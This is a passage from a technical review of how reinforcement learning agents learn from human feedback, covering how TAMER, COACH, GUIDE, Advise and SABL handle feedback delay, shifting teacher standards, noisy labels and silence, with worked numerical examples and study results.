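Even so, most of the failed sessions came from mismatches between what Knox saw and what the robot recorded. The wheels responded slowly to a change of action, so Knox could still be watching and rewarding a turn when the robot had already begun recording another action. The long steps were partly meant to reduce this problem. The most common cause of failure was the object moving out of range of the tracking cameras. The robot then kept using the object's last known position, while Knox gave rewards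 for the position he could see. After the team added an alarm for lost tracking, he taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive sessions. Knowing his reaction time perfectly would not have prevented these errors, because the robot's data did not match the state he was judging.

### Deep TAMER: waiting for the pins to fall

These early agents used a handful of features. Warnell and colleagues trained an agent to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images. Each state was the last two frames, which together contain 51,200 numbers. Before any teaching, they trained a neural network to compress the frames to 100 numbers. A second, small network then learned to predict the teacher's reward from those numbers. The teacher made only about a thousand presses in a 15-minute session, so the agent stored each one and learned from it repeatedly.

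Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes and an expert game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine trainers produced an agent that played better than they did. Two deep reinforcement learning algorithms that learned from the game's score made no progress in the same time. The original TAMER, with a linear model and nine trainers of its own, also failed. It differs from the newer method in its model, loss and reuse of old presses, so the comparison does not show which loss is better.

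The main experiment used a uniform distribution of delays that ended at 4 seconds. In a smaller comparison, another eight people trained agents that used the gamma distribution from the reaction-time study, and those agents did worse. The trainers had tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their presses came two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. The gamma distribution puts less than 2 per cent of its weight on delays of more than two seconds, while a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds puts more than half there.

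This result fits poorly with the second view. The trainers watched what happened and then judged it, rather than pressing as soon as they could forecast the result, so reaction time was not the only delay. Their presses carried information about consequences, but the agent could use it only because every consequence arrived within four seconds. In a task like the tray, where a bad placement might cause a spill a minute later, a teacher who waits for results would give rewards that no short window could match to the right step.

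Widening the window also has a drawback. Bowling ran at about 20 frames a second, so a 3.8-second window contains about 76 steps, each with a weight of about 1.3 per cent. The agent threw the ball or put spin on it in one or two of those steps. In the rest it was mostly waiting for the ball, and those steps got the same label.

### DQN-TAMER: what happens if the agent ignores delay

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) tested delayed feedback with a simulated teacher. In one task, an agent had to cross an eight-by-eight maze. A program gave it +1 for each move that reduced its distance to the goal and −1 for any other. Its feedback arrived immediately with probability 0.3, one step late with probability 0.6 and two steps late with probability 0.1. The program also withheld feedback at random.

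Adding feedback to the maze's own reward helped a standard reinforcement learning agent when the feedback arrived immediately. With a delay averaging less than one step, an agent that didn't account for the delay did only about as well as one with no feedback.

DQN-TAMER keeps two models, one of the teacher's reward and one of the return from the environment, and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on the teacher's model shrinks over time, so the agent comes to rely on the environment. To match feedback to steps, it treated delays of zero, one and two steps as equally likely. They were not, but it still did better than the other agents. A rough estimate of the delay may therefore be enough, although the wrong distribution here covered the same three delays as the right one.

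*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) objects that simulated feedback of this kind may not represent real people, whose feedback leans positive, changes over time and depends on what the agent is doing. The simulation also cannot test the second view, because the program's feedback always applied to exactly one move. Arakawa's team did run one demonstration with a real person, whose facial expressions were used to train a small robot car to drive through a maze. Software classed a happy face as +1 and expressions such as anger or sadness as −1. The car learned well, even though the software got the sign wrong about 15 per cent of the time.

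### GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE: ratings at every step

More recent systems use different feedback signals. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that button presses and similar explicit signals demand too much attention in fast, real-time settings, and looks for feedback that people give unintentionally. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) still use deliberate feedback, but the trainer moves a mouse pointer over a scale instead of pressing a button. The agent reads a value between −1 and +1 at every step.

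GUIDE handles delay with a fixed shift for each game. The agent credits each rating to what it was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling, or one second earlier in two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. In the weights above, a single step gets a weight of 1 and the rest get 0. Zhang, Ji and colleagues chose the shifts after trying the tasks themselves. They argue that a constant delay is a reasonable assumption when the trainer rates continuously, because the trainer doesn't make a separate decision to press a button.

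A continuous rating brings back the problem of silence in another form. If a trainer looks away with the pointer at +0.5, the agent receives approval for every step until she looks back.

GUIDE also follows only half of the second view. Like TAMER, it matches each rating to a recent step. But then, as the first view recommends, it adds the rating to the reward from the environment and maximises the sum over time, with a discount factor of 0.99. In the two maze games, the environment gives a reward of −1 for every step. If the ratings are added unscaled, even the highest one only brings the total for a step to 0, so no circuit of steps can have a positive total reward.

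Fifty people with no experience of the system each gave ten minutes of feedback per game, and a model of their ratings then supplied the feedback. In Bowling, all the methods performed similarly. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than an improved version of Deep TAMER's. This doesn't show that a fixed shift is better than a window, or that ratings should be added up, because the Deep TAMER agents also received separate presses instead of continuous ratings and had no access to the reward for reaching the treasure or catching the opponent.

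The ratings that GUIDE collected have since given evidence against a fixed H. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) found that the same trainer often gave very different ratings to moments at least 100 steps apart in which the agent was doing nearly the same thing. They suggest that trainers reward exploration early and later expect the agent to head for its goal. Knox and colleagues had predicted something similar from dog training, where an owner first rewards a dog for approaching a wall and later only for touching it. They advised using learning algorithms that give recent rewards more influence.

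Pref-GUIDE instead stops treating a rating as an absolute score. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover five seconds, and compares every pair, making 45 comparisons. If two ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale, it records a tie. Otherwise the behaviour with the higher rating wins. A model r then learns to predict the winners:

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

For example, if r is 1 for A and 0 for B, A should win about 73 per cent of the time. A trainer who becomes stricter over ten minutes causes little error, because the method never compares her early ratings with her late ones.

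Pref-GUIDE adds no delay model of its own and starts from the pairs of behaviour and rating in GUIDE's data. Its short windows may make timing errors matter more, because a rating that arrives one second late can easily reverse a comparison between two behaviours one second apart, but hardly affects a comparison between two behaviours minutes apart.

Agents trained this way did better than GUIDE in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people with the highest scores on a set of cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, they did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure. A second version decided each comparison by majority vote across the models of all 50 people. It did the best of the three in every game, and in the two maze games it also beat a reward function that experts had written. Voting can cancel out one person's lapses, but it also removes any real differences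 in what people want, which Cobot's separate policies were meant to preserve.

Researchers are still working on delay. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), for example, deals with interventions that come late.

### Different delays, long stretches and coming actions

The second view depends on a suitable delay distribution, and the studies so far suggest that no single one fits everyone. Knox used 0.2 to 0.8 seconds with Nexi, while the trainers in Bowling took two to four seconds. Zhang, Ji and colleagues needed different shifts for different games. They also found that people with faster reflexes trained better agents in Hide-and-Seek, and suggest that their ratings lined up better with the agent's actions. The study used one shift for all 50 people, so a slower person's ratings would have been assigned to the wrong steps. But people with fast reflexes may also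 be better trainers for other reasons, so the finding is only suggestive.

Knox and colleagues propose first giving each trainer a short reaction test and using the results to adjust the gamma distribution, though they do not report trying it. This would help with differences in delay between people, but not between events. The same teacher might press almost at once when the cup topples but take several seconds to decide that the robot has been moving too cautiously.

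Spoken feedback has no single moment of delivery. Knierim, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, recorded someone saying "yes" and "no" while playing three Atari games. The words lasted 0.61 to 0.76 seconds on average, depending on the game, which is at least as long as the whole range of delays Knox allowed for Nexi. An agent that measures delay from the start of the word will often credit a different step than one that measures from the end.

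A press may also be about a long stretch of behaviour. Suppose the teacher approves of how the robot carried the cup all the way from the table to the lamp, which took six seconds, or 20 steps of 0.3 seconds. With the tabulated weights, the last three steps get all the credit. A longer window would include the other 17, but it would also spread the credit for a press about a single step over many steps. The agent can't tell which window to use, because approval of the whole passage and approval of only the last step both arrive as +1.

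Rewards for coming actions are a harder problem. This kind of delay distribution cannot represent them, because it gives zero weight to any step that begins after the press. If a robot is walking towards a cliff and the teacher presses "bad" to stop it, TAMER lowers its prediction for the steps the robot has just taken, which may have been harmless. It lowers its prediction for the step over the edge only if the model treats that step as similar to those. Knox and colleagues conjecture that people often reward what they expect an agent to do, and the cake-baking volunteers mentioned earlier did so. The person that Knierim and colleagues recorded also used "yes" and "no" both to react to events and to anticipate them, so the researchers counted the half-second before and after each word. That person was playing the games rather than watching an agent learn, and so knew what was coming.

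Letting f cover negative delays would be easy, but the agent would then have to divide each press between past and future steps. Knox and colleagues see no obvious way to do this from the number alone, and suggest that the agent may need another cue from the teacher to tell which she means.

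## The third view: a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour

A teacher may praise the tray robot's first slow step beside the table but ignore its fiftieth. Under the second view, she must have changed her mind or lost interest, because H(s, a) gives the same step the same reward every time. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people judge an action against what the agent usually does, so "good" means "better than usual". On this view, she praises the first slow step because it is an improvement, and she may stop once slow steps are routine.

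On this view, a reward refers to the agent's current policy as well as its state and action. No fixed function of state and action can fit such a signal, because the correct prediction changes as the agent learns. Earlier work hinted at this, since trainers often gave less feedback as training went on, but fatigue would have the same effect. In a user study by MacGlashan and colleagues, people tended to reward a simulated dog's step if they had seen the dog behave worse before, and to punish the same step otherwise.

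### Advantage as feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human reward resembles the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the agent picks each action.

Suppose that beside the table a slow step is worth 10 and a quick step is worth 6, and the robot's behaviour everywhere else stays the same. As the robot learns to prefer the slow step, V rises and both advantages fall.

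| Probability of a slow step | V | Advantage of a slow step | Advantage of a quick step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 | −3.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −4 |

This pattern matches three habits that behaviour analysts (psychologists who study how consequences change behaviour) teach to animal trainers. One, called diminishing returns, is to praise an action less as the learner adopts it. The praise for a slow step falls from 2 to 0.4 to 0, so the teacher does less work as the robot improves and never has to announce the end of training.

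Another is differential feedback, in which the size of the reward reflects the size of the improvement. If a quick step were worth 9 instead of 6, a slow step chosen half the time would have an advantage of only 0.5. Large rewards therefore show the learner which decisions matter most.

In policy shaping, the trainer praises a mediocre action while it is still an improvement and punishes it once the agent usually does better. An earlier version of MacGlashan and colleagues' paper illustrates this with three actions. Suppose the robot can also run, which is worth 2. A quick step has an advantage of about +4 if the robot nearly always runs, and about −4 once it nearly always takes slow steps. TAMER has to fit one number to both judgements, and that number would be near 0 if there were equal amounts of each.

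Exact advantages would also average zero at every stage of training, since 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × (−3.6) = 0. A falling average, like Cobot's, would then not be a sign of failure. But nearly all the Tetris and Mountain Car trainers gave more positive reward than negative, so their feedback did not average zero and could only have approximated an advantage.

### From the policy gradient to COACH

MacGlashan and colleagues based the algorithm COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this view. COACH adjusts the policy directly, without learning a model of the teacher's reward.

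The policy has parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network. Let ρ be the expected return from the start of the task, and let ∇ stand for the direction in which changing θ increases a quantity fastest. A theorem that Sutton and colleagues published in 1999 gives that direction for ρ:

∇ρ = Σ d(s) Σ ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a), summed over all states and actions.

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counted for less. The agent can't compute this sum, because it doesn't know Q and can't try every action everywhere. But it can estimate the sum from its own experience. It takes action a with probability π(s, a), so common actions would count too often unless it divides by that probability:

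Δθ = α Q(s, a) ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The learning rate α scales each change. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) leaves the average change the same because the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1. Their gradients therefore add up to 0, and any number that is the same for every action cancels out. This means the agent can use the advantage in place of Q.

In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the policy is the "actor" and a learned estimate of value, the "critic", supplies an estimate of the advantage. COACH replaces the critic with the teacher's feedback f:

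Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

For example, suppose a single parameter θ controls the probability p of a slow step, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The fraction ∇π / π is then 1 − p after a slow step and −p after a quick one. At p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, feedback of +2 after a slow step raises θ by 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and so does feedback of −2 after a quick step. Either way, p rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the teacher gives no feedback, f is 0 and the policy does not change.

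"Convergent" means that the policy is guaranteed to reach a local optimum, where no small change to θ would improve it. The guarantee assumes that the agent samples its actions from its policy and that the teacher's feedback for each action equals, on average, Q(s, a) minus a number that depends only on the state. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher could give exact advantages only if she could "peer inside" the agent and read its policy. In practice she estimates the policy from what she sees the agent do.

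### Delay and the eligibility trace

The basic update needs a judgement of each action, but a robot that makes 30 decisions a second gets a press for very few of them, and each press is late. Real-time COACH deals with this by keeping an eligibility trace, a running record of recent steps. At each time step, the agent updates the trace e and then the policy:

e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), for the state and action d steps ago,

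θ ← θ + α f e.

The delay d allows for the teacher's reaction time. The decay rate λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older steps fade from the trace. If the teacher presses several times within one step, the agent adds the presses together.

In their robot experiment, MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6 steps, or about 0.2 seconds, and used λ = 0.95 for ordinary presses. A step 0.2 seconds before the press therefore has full weight, one 0.8 seconds before has about 40 per cent, and one 2 seconds before has about 6 per cent. The weights decrease gradually, unlike TAMER's window, which cuts off sharply.

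The teacher can also choose between traces. The robot had a second trace with λ = 0.9999, which it used only when the teacher pressed a special +4 button. With this trace, a step two minutes old keeps about 70 per cent of its weight, so one press can reward a long stretch of behaviour.

A trace has a side effect, because it credits each step with the feedback for later steps as well. Ignoring the delay, the total credit for a step at time t is

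fₜ + λfₜ₊₁ + λ²fₜ₊₂ + …

This is a discounted return with λ as the discount factor, so the agent is adding up human rewards, as in the first view. If the feedback is exactly the advantage, the later terms add noise to the credit but do not bias it, because the agent's later advantages average zero whatever it does now. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a proof for a variant of COACH.

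### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested Real-time COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to move forward, move backward, turn either way or do nothing. The room contained a pink ball, which the trainer could move, and a fixed cylinder with an orange top.

The robot received only noisy features of the camera image. The researchers picked out the two objects' colours, added up the amount of each colour in every cell of an 8-by-8 grid, and passed the totals through thresholds that gave a rough indication of distance. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, could not see these features and gave +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller.

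The robot learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

- In "push–pull", it approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
- In "hide", it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a far one.
- In "ball following", it went to the ball.
- In "alternate", it went back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. The trainer taught it to approach each object and then turn away, one object at a time, before putting both in view.
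- In "cylinder navigation", it went to the cylinder. The trainer first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder and pressed +4. Afterwards it made the trip without the ball.

For comparison, the team also trained the robot with TAMER, using the same features and the delays of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that Knox had used with Nexi. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but not the last two. It also tended to forget what it had learned earlier when it learned something new.

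The researchers traced this forgetting to trainers giving less praise over time, and built a case that reproduced it reliably. They wanted the robot to stay still whenever the ball was present and to move forward if it saw only the cylinder. They first rewarded staying with many rapid presses, which TAMER added into one large reward, and then taught the robot to move forward for the cylinder. When both objects appeared, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it with a single press, and the robot then drove forward. For instance, if TAMER had predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 2 for moving forward, a reward of 1 for staying could pull the prediction for staying below 2. In COACH, any positive reward for staying makes staying more likely.

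This is a problem for the second view if teachers praise less over time, but the experiment as a whole is weaker evidence. The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately used diminishing returns and differential feedback, and the paper reports no success rates. COACH's success with the lure depended on its long trace, which TAMER lacked, not on treating feedback as an advantage. The robot also used a variant of the update that changes the preference for each action directly, so the convergence argument above does not necessarily apply.

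### Deep COACH

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) extended COACH to raw images from the video game Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, they first trained a network to compress images, here using 10,000 frames of random play. They then froze it and used the teacher's feedback to train only a small network on top of it.

Deep COACH stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. Each press closes a window of up to ten steps, and the agent computes a separate trace for each window it replays. It also multiplies each step's contribution by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the agent took it. This corrects for actions that have since become more or less likely.

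The correction does not update the teacher's judgement, which is a problem if feedback depends on the policy. If the teacher praised a quick step when the robot usually ran, that praise stays in memory after the robot has learned to walk slowly, even though the teacher would now punish the same step. Arumugam and colleagues did not limit how much feedback the agent stored.

Two of the paper's authors trained the agents. In one task, the agent had to reach a gold block in the middle of a 10-by-10 room. Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both learned to reach it consistently within a few episodes, although Deep TAMER needed many presses before its behaviour changed. In the other task, the agent had to walk clockwise around the edge of the room. Deep COACH learned this with occasional lapses, while Deep TAMER stopped often and sometimes got stuck turning left and right. Deep COACH needed 10 to 15 minutes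 and fewer than 100 presses in each task. The third view predicts that trainers will press less as the agent improves, and these trainers did, but they had designed the algorithm around that prediction.

The way Deep COACH chooses actions conflicts with the view more directly. It always takes the action with the highest probability, because random actions make behaviour hard for a trainer to read. If an agent always takes the same action in a state, V(s) equals the value of that action, so the action's advantage is exactly 0 however bad it is. A teacher who gave exact advantages for the behaviour she could see would therefore never give any feedback. The trainers did give feedback, and in the gold block task most of it was negative and came early on. They were evidently comparing the agent's behaviour with what they wanted it to do. Arumugam and colleagues describe the feedback as a judgement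 relative to "the trainer's desired policy", which is a different baseline from the agent's current policy.

Deep COACH may work anyway because its designers kept the network's action probabilities close to equal. They rewarded entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices, so that a few presses could change the most probable action. Calling a worse-than-average action "bad" is then roughly correct for the network's policy, even though the trainer sees only the most probable action.

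### When the feedback is only roughly an advantage

More recent systems also use relative feedback. *CueLearner* (2025) learns a model of a trainer's feedback on a base policy's actions and applies the model repeatedly to refine those actions. The original feedback covers only the base policy's actions, so one version collects new feedback on the refined actions and retrains the model. This takes more of the trainer's time.

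Ji and Chen found some indirect support for a moving baseline when they turned ratings into comparisons. Their agents did worse when the compared ratings came from anywhere in a session instead of within five seconds of each other. An agent's policy changes little in five seconds, so the trainer's baseline should too. But a trainer who grew stricter or more tired would produce the same result.

COACH tolerates some errors in the baseline. Suppose the robot takes a slow step nine times in ten, but the teacher thinks it does so only half the time. She gives +2 and −2 when the true advantages are 0.4 and −3.6. The gap between the two actions is 4 in both cases, so the average change in θ is the same, 0.036 per step at α = 0.1. Adding a constant to all her feedback also leaves the average change the same. Over a few dozen presses, though, chance can affect what the robot learns. If she praises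 every step, each quick step makes quick steps more likely, and the robot may settle on them before it has tried enough slow ones.

Errors that differ between actions do not cancel out. A teacher with two buttons, +1 and −1, cannot express that a spill is far worse than a slow delivery. If she presses +1 the nine times in ten that a quick step saves time, and −1 the one time it spills the coffee, her average feedback for quick steps is +0.8. If she gives slow steps less than that on average, the robot will learn to take quick ones, however bad a spill is.

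The teacher can also misjudge what the robot will do next. An action's value depends on the behaviour that follows it, so she might approve of a quick step towards the lamp because she wrongly believes the robot has learned to slow down there. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, point out that teachers usually rely on visible behaviour to infer what a robot has learned. Teachers may not notice learning until the change is large. In some of the 20 studies they reviewed, the robot did not learn, but its scripted movements and gaze made it appear to adapt, and teachers changed their teaching in response. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) notes that researchers have studied how agents learn from feedback more than whether users can tell if their feedback improved the policy.

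### Teachers who keep praising

Some teachers may keep praising an action long after the agent has mastered it. Shah and colleagues model this as feedback that, throughout training, is 1 when the agent takes the action the teacher has in mind and 0 otherwise.

For a single decision without a trace, COACH handles this well. If the teacher gives +1 for every slow step and 0 for every quick one, θ rises by an average of αp(1 − p) per step. This is a quarter of the rate with exact advantages, but θ still moves in the right direction.

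Continued praise makes a habit hard to change. As p approaches 1, the factor 1 − p approaches 0, so punishing the usual action has almost no effect. At α = 0.1, a press of −1 after a slow step lowers θ by 0.01 when p is 0.9 but by only 0.0001 when p is 0.999. Arumugam and colleagues saw a similar problem in the original COACH, which sometimes kept repeating one action whatever the feedback. They suspect the cause was learning a few actions directly from many image features.

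With a long trace, constant praise brings back the problems of the first view, because later feedback no longer averages zero. Shah and colleagues also object that COACH has no discount factor and so behaves as if the factor were 1. In their example, one route earns 4 and then 10, while the other earns 10 immediately. The first route is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH would always choose it.

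Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the episode began, and does not decay the trace. They prove that it converges when the feedback is an ordinary reward, constant praise for the correct action or an exact advantage, though possibly only to a local optimum or a saddle point. In a simulated 10-by-10 grid, it performed well with all three kinds of feedback.

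The proof for constant praise assumes that a perfect agent collects praise forever, for a total of 1 + γ + γ² + … In a task that ends at the goal, the praise ends there too, and positive circuits become a problem again. At γ = 0.9, repeatedly stepping back for 0 and forward for 1 is worth more than the 1 for finishing. A short trace avoids this problem for a teacher who never stops praising, but it also prevents her from rewarding a whole journey with one press, the way the TurtleBot's trainer did with the lure.

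## The fourth view: evidence about which behaviour the teacher wants

In the fourth view, a reward is a message rather than a value to maximise, and the agent should infer which target behaviour would make a teacher send it. If the tray robot's teacher presses "good" after a slow step beside the table, she probably wants slow steps there. A second press should increase the robot's confidence in this, but it doesn't make slow steps any better. Ho and colleagues' experiments on teaching as communication, described later, are also relevant to this idea.

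Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, object that converting feedback into numbers is always arbitrary. If "OK" counts as +1, "good" could be +3 or +17. If silence counts as 0, the agent can't tell whether to carry on, because it avoided a −1, or to try something else, because it missed a +1. According to Bahrpeyma, the central theoretical contribution of research on interactive shaping is the recognition that human feedback is not an MDP reward.

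### Advise

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, based an algorithm called Advise on this view. After each action, the agent may receive the label "right" or "wrong". The teacher knows the best action, but noise makes some labels incorrect. The consistency C is the probability that a label is correct, so labels with C = 0.5 are no better than coin tosses.

Suppose an action in some state has received r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of those labels is proportional to Cʳ(1 − C)ʷ. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ʳCʷ. Starting from even odds, the probability that the action is optimal is therefore

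Cᴰ / (Cᴰ + (1 − C)ᴰ), where D = r − w.

With C = 0.8 and D = 2, this is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. With C = 0.55, the same labels give 0.60. Only the difference between the two counts matters, so five "right" labels and three "wrong" ones give the same result as two "right" labels alone.

Griffith and colleagues also assume that the teacher has exactly one optimal action in mind for each state. Evidence for one action is then evidence against the others, and the probability π_F(a) that action a is the one she wants is proportional to

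C^D(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of D for the other actions).

The agent also learns from the environment's reward. It uses Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each action value instead of a single estimate. The agent draws values from these distributions many times and counts how often each action has the highest value. This gives π_R(a), the agent's probability that action a is best. Advise multiplies π_R by π_F and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

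For example, suppose the tray robot's own experience favours quick steps because they get it to the counter sooner, but the teacher has twice labelled the slow step "right". With C = 0.8, the result is as follows.

| Action | Robot's own policy | D | Policy from the labels | Combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow step | 0.2 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Quick step | 0.6 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
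| Set down the tray | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Multiplying the probabilities from two sources of evidence is the correct way to combine them if their errors are independent. It also gives each source the right amount of influence without a separate setting. When a robot has little experience, its policy gives every action nearly the same probability, so the teacher's labels largely determine which action it chooses. Once experience has made it almost certain of an action, it takes many labels to change that choice.

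Advise never changes the reward function, so a teacher's praise can't create a positive circuit. Methods like Advise are called policy shaping. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) says that policy shaping gets better results than methods that add feedback to the reward because it keeps feedback separate from the reward.

### Rare and unreliable labels

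Griffith and colleagues tested Advise in small versions of two arcade games, Pac-Man on a 5-by-5 grid and Frogger on a 4-by-4 grid. A simulated teacher supplied the labels, so the researchers could control their frequency and accuracy. Each result is an average of 500 runs of 300 games.

They compared Advise with three other ways of combining feedback with Bayesian Q-learning. Reward shaping adds the feedback to the environment's reward. Action biasing adds it to the action values, but only when the agent chooses an action. With control sharing, the agent sometimes chooses its action from the feedback alone. Action biasing and control sharing had been the most consistent of the eight methods Knox and Stone tried. The table gives the Pac-Man results on a scale where 0 means the agent did no better than one learning without a teacher.

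| Labels | Advise | Action biasing | Control sharing | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always correct | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| After 10% of actions, always correct | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| After every action, 55% correct | −0.01 | −0.33 | −2.87 | −0.47 |
| After 50% of actions, 80% correct | 0.13 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.17 |

Advise's main advantage was that bad labels did little harm. With labels barely better than chance, an agent using Advise learned about as well as it would have alone, while agents using the other methods did worse than they would have alone. Action biasing and reward shaping both did better than Advise in the last row. In Frogger, Advise had the best score in every case but one, where labels were 55 per cent correct and action biasing scored 0.05 while Advise scored 0.02.

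Reward shaping also produced loops like those described under the first view. When labels were rare or unreliable, Pac-Man sometimes moved back and forth between two squares until the ghost came near. In Frogger, where nothing chased the agent, the researchers had to keep the reward for each label very small to prevent endless loops.

The comparison favours Advise in one respect, because it had the true value of C. The researchers had tuned the other methods for perfect labels and kept those settings throughout. They argue that this fairly reflects a practical difference, since C depends only on the teacher, while the other methods' settings also depend on the game. In a larger Frogger with 33,360 states, Advise still helped the agent, but the other methods made almost no difference without new settings.

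The agent doesn't know a real teacher's C, so it has to assume a value. When the true C was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, the labels became almost useless. Assuming a C of 1.0 sped up learning in these two games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that trusting the labels too much can lead to a poor policy, especially when labels are rare.

Later work estimates C during learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) describes a simulation with eight trainers whose consistency ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The agent's estimates approached the true values. Assuming a consistency of 0.8 for every trainer seriously harmed learning. A trainer who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right if the agent has an accurate estimate of C, because it can then reverse every label. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025)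 also builds on Advise.

Advise keeps a separate count for every state and action, which isn't practical when there are too many states to revisit. *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, by Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, replaces the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is optimal, and treats each label as noisy evidence of whether it is. They tested the method only in simulation, where on average it matched or beat the alternatives.

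### SABL and the meaning of silence

Advise ignores silence, but silence can be informative if the agent knows the teacher's habits. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and rarely punish mistakes, so a missing treat suggests that the dog made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence suggests that the dog behaved correctly.

Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, built this idea into an algorithm called SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning). In their model, the teacher first judges whether an action fits her target behaviour, and misjudges it with probability ε. If she thinks it is correct, she stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise praises it. If she thinks it is wrong, she stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise punishes it. The probability of silence is therefore

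(1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ after a correct action, and

εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ after a wrong one.

Suppose a teacher who makes no errors stays silent after 90 per cent of correct actions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, her silence makes it 90 per cent likely to be correct, since 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. Given even odds, this result depends entirely on how often she stays silent after each kind of action.

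| Teacher's habit | Silent after correct actions | Silent after wrong actions | Chance that an action met with silence is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly punishes | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Mostly praises | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | 50% |

Silence is uninformative only in the last case, where it is equally common after correct and wrong actions. Otherwise, repeated silence strengthens the evidence. If the teacher who mostly punishes is silent twice after the same action, the chance that the action is correct rises to about 99 per cent. Errors weaken the evidence slightly. With ε = 0.05, a single silence from this teacher makes it 86 per cent likely that the action is correct.

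SABL starts by treating every action in a situation as equally likely to be the one the teacher wants. After each response, including silence, it multiplies each action's probability by how likely the teacher would be to respond that way if she wanted that action, and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. It always takes the most probable action. If the teacher presses several times after one action, SABL counts only the last press, so she can correct a mistake immediately.

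### Inferring the teacher's habit

SABL needs the values of μ⁺ and μ⁻ in advance. A second algorithm, I-SABL (inferring SABL), estimates them from situations where explicit feedback has already made the correct action clear.

For example, suppose repeated praise has convinced the tray robot that slow steps are correct beside the table. The teacher praised nine of ten slow steps there but punished only one of ten quick steps, so the robot infers that she usually praises good actions and ignores bad ones. If she is then silent after a quick step beside the lamp, the robot can treat the silence as a sign that quick steps are wrong there too, although she has never punished one in that spot.

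I-SABL does this by alternating between two calculations. Using its current guess at the target behaviour, it works out how probable each combination of μ⁺ and μ⁻ is. It then uses those probabilities to revise its guess, choosing for each situation the action with the highest score:

α × (times praised − times punished) + β × (times met with silence).

The weight α is positive as long as the teacher is right more often than wrong. The weight β is positive if silence seems more common after correct actions and negative if it seems more common after wrong ones. The algorithm repeats the two calculations until its estimate stops changing.

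*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) describes both algorithms and their tests more fully. In one simulation, an agent in a 15-by-15 grid had to identify which of 192 behaviours a simulated teacher wanted. When the teacher mostly praised, SABL needed about 65 steps if it was given that information and 153 if it ignored silence. If it was set to assume that she mostly punished, it failed in most runs because it treated her silence after each mistake as approval. I-SABL needed about 69 steps without being told whether she mostly praised or punished.

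### How people used silence

In two online studies, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to teach a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run up, down, left or right towards it. The dog's choice had no effect on where the next rat appeared, so the volunteers had no long-term consequences to judge.

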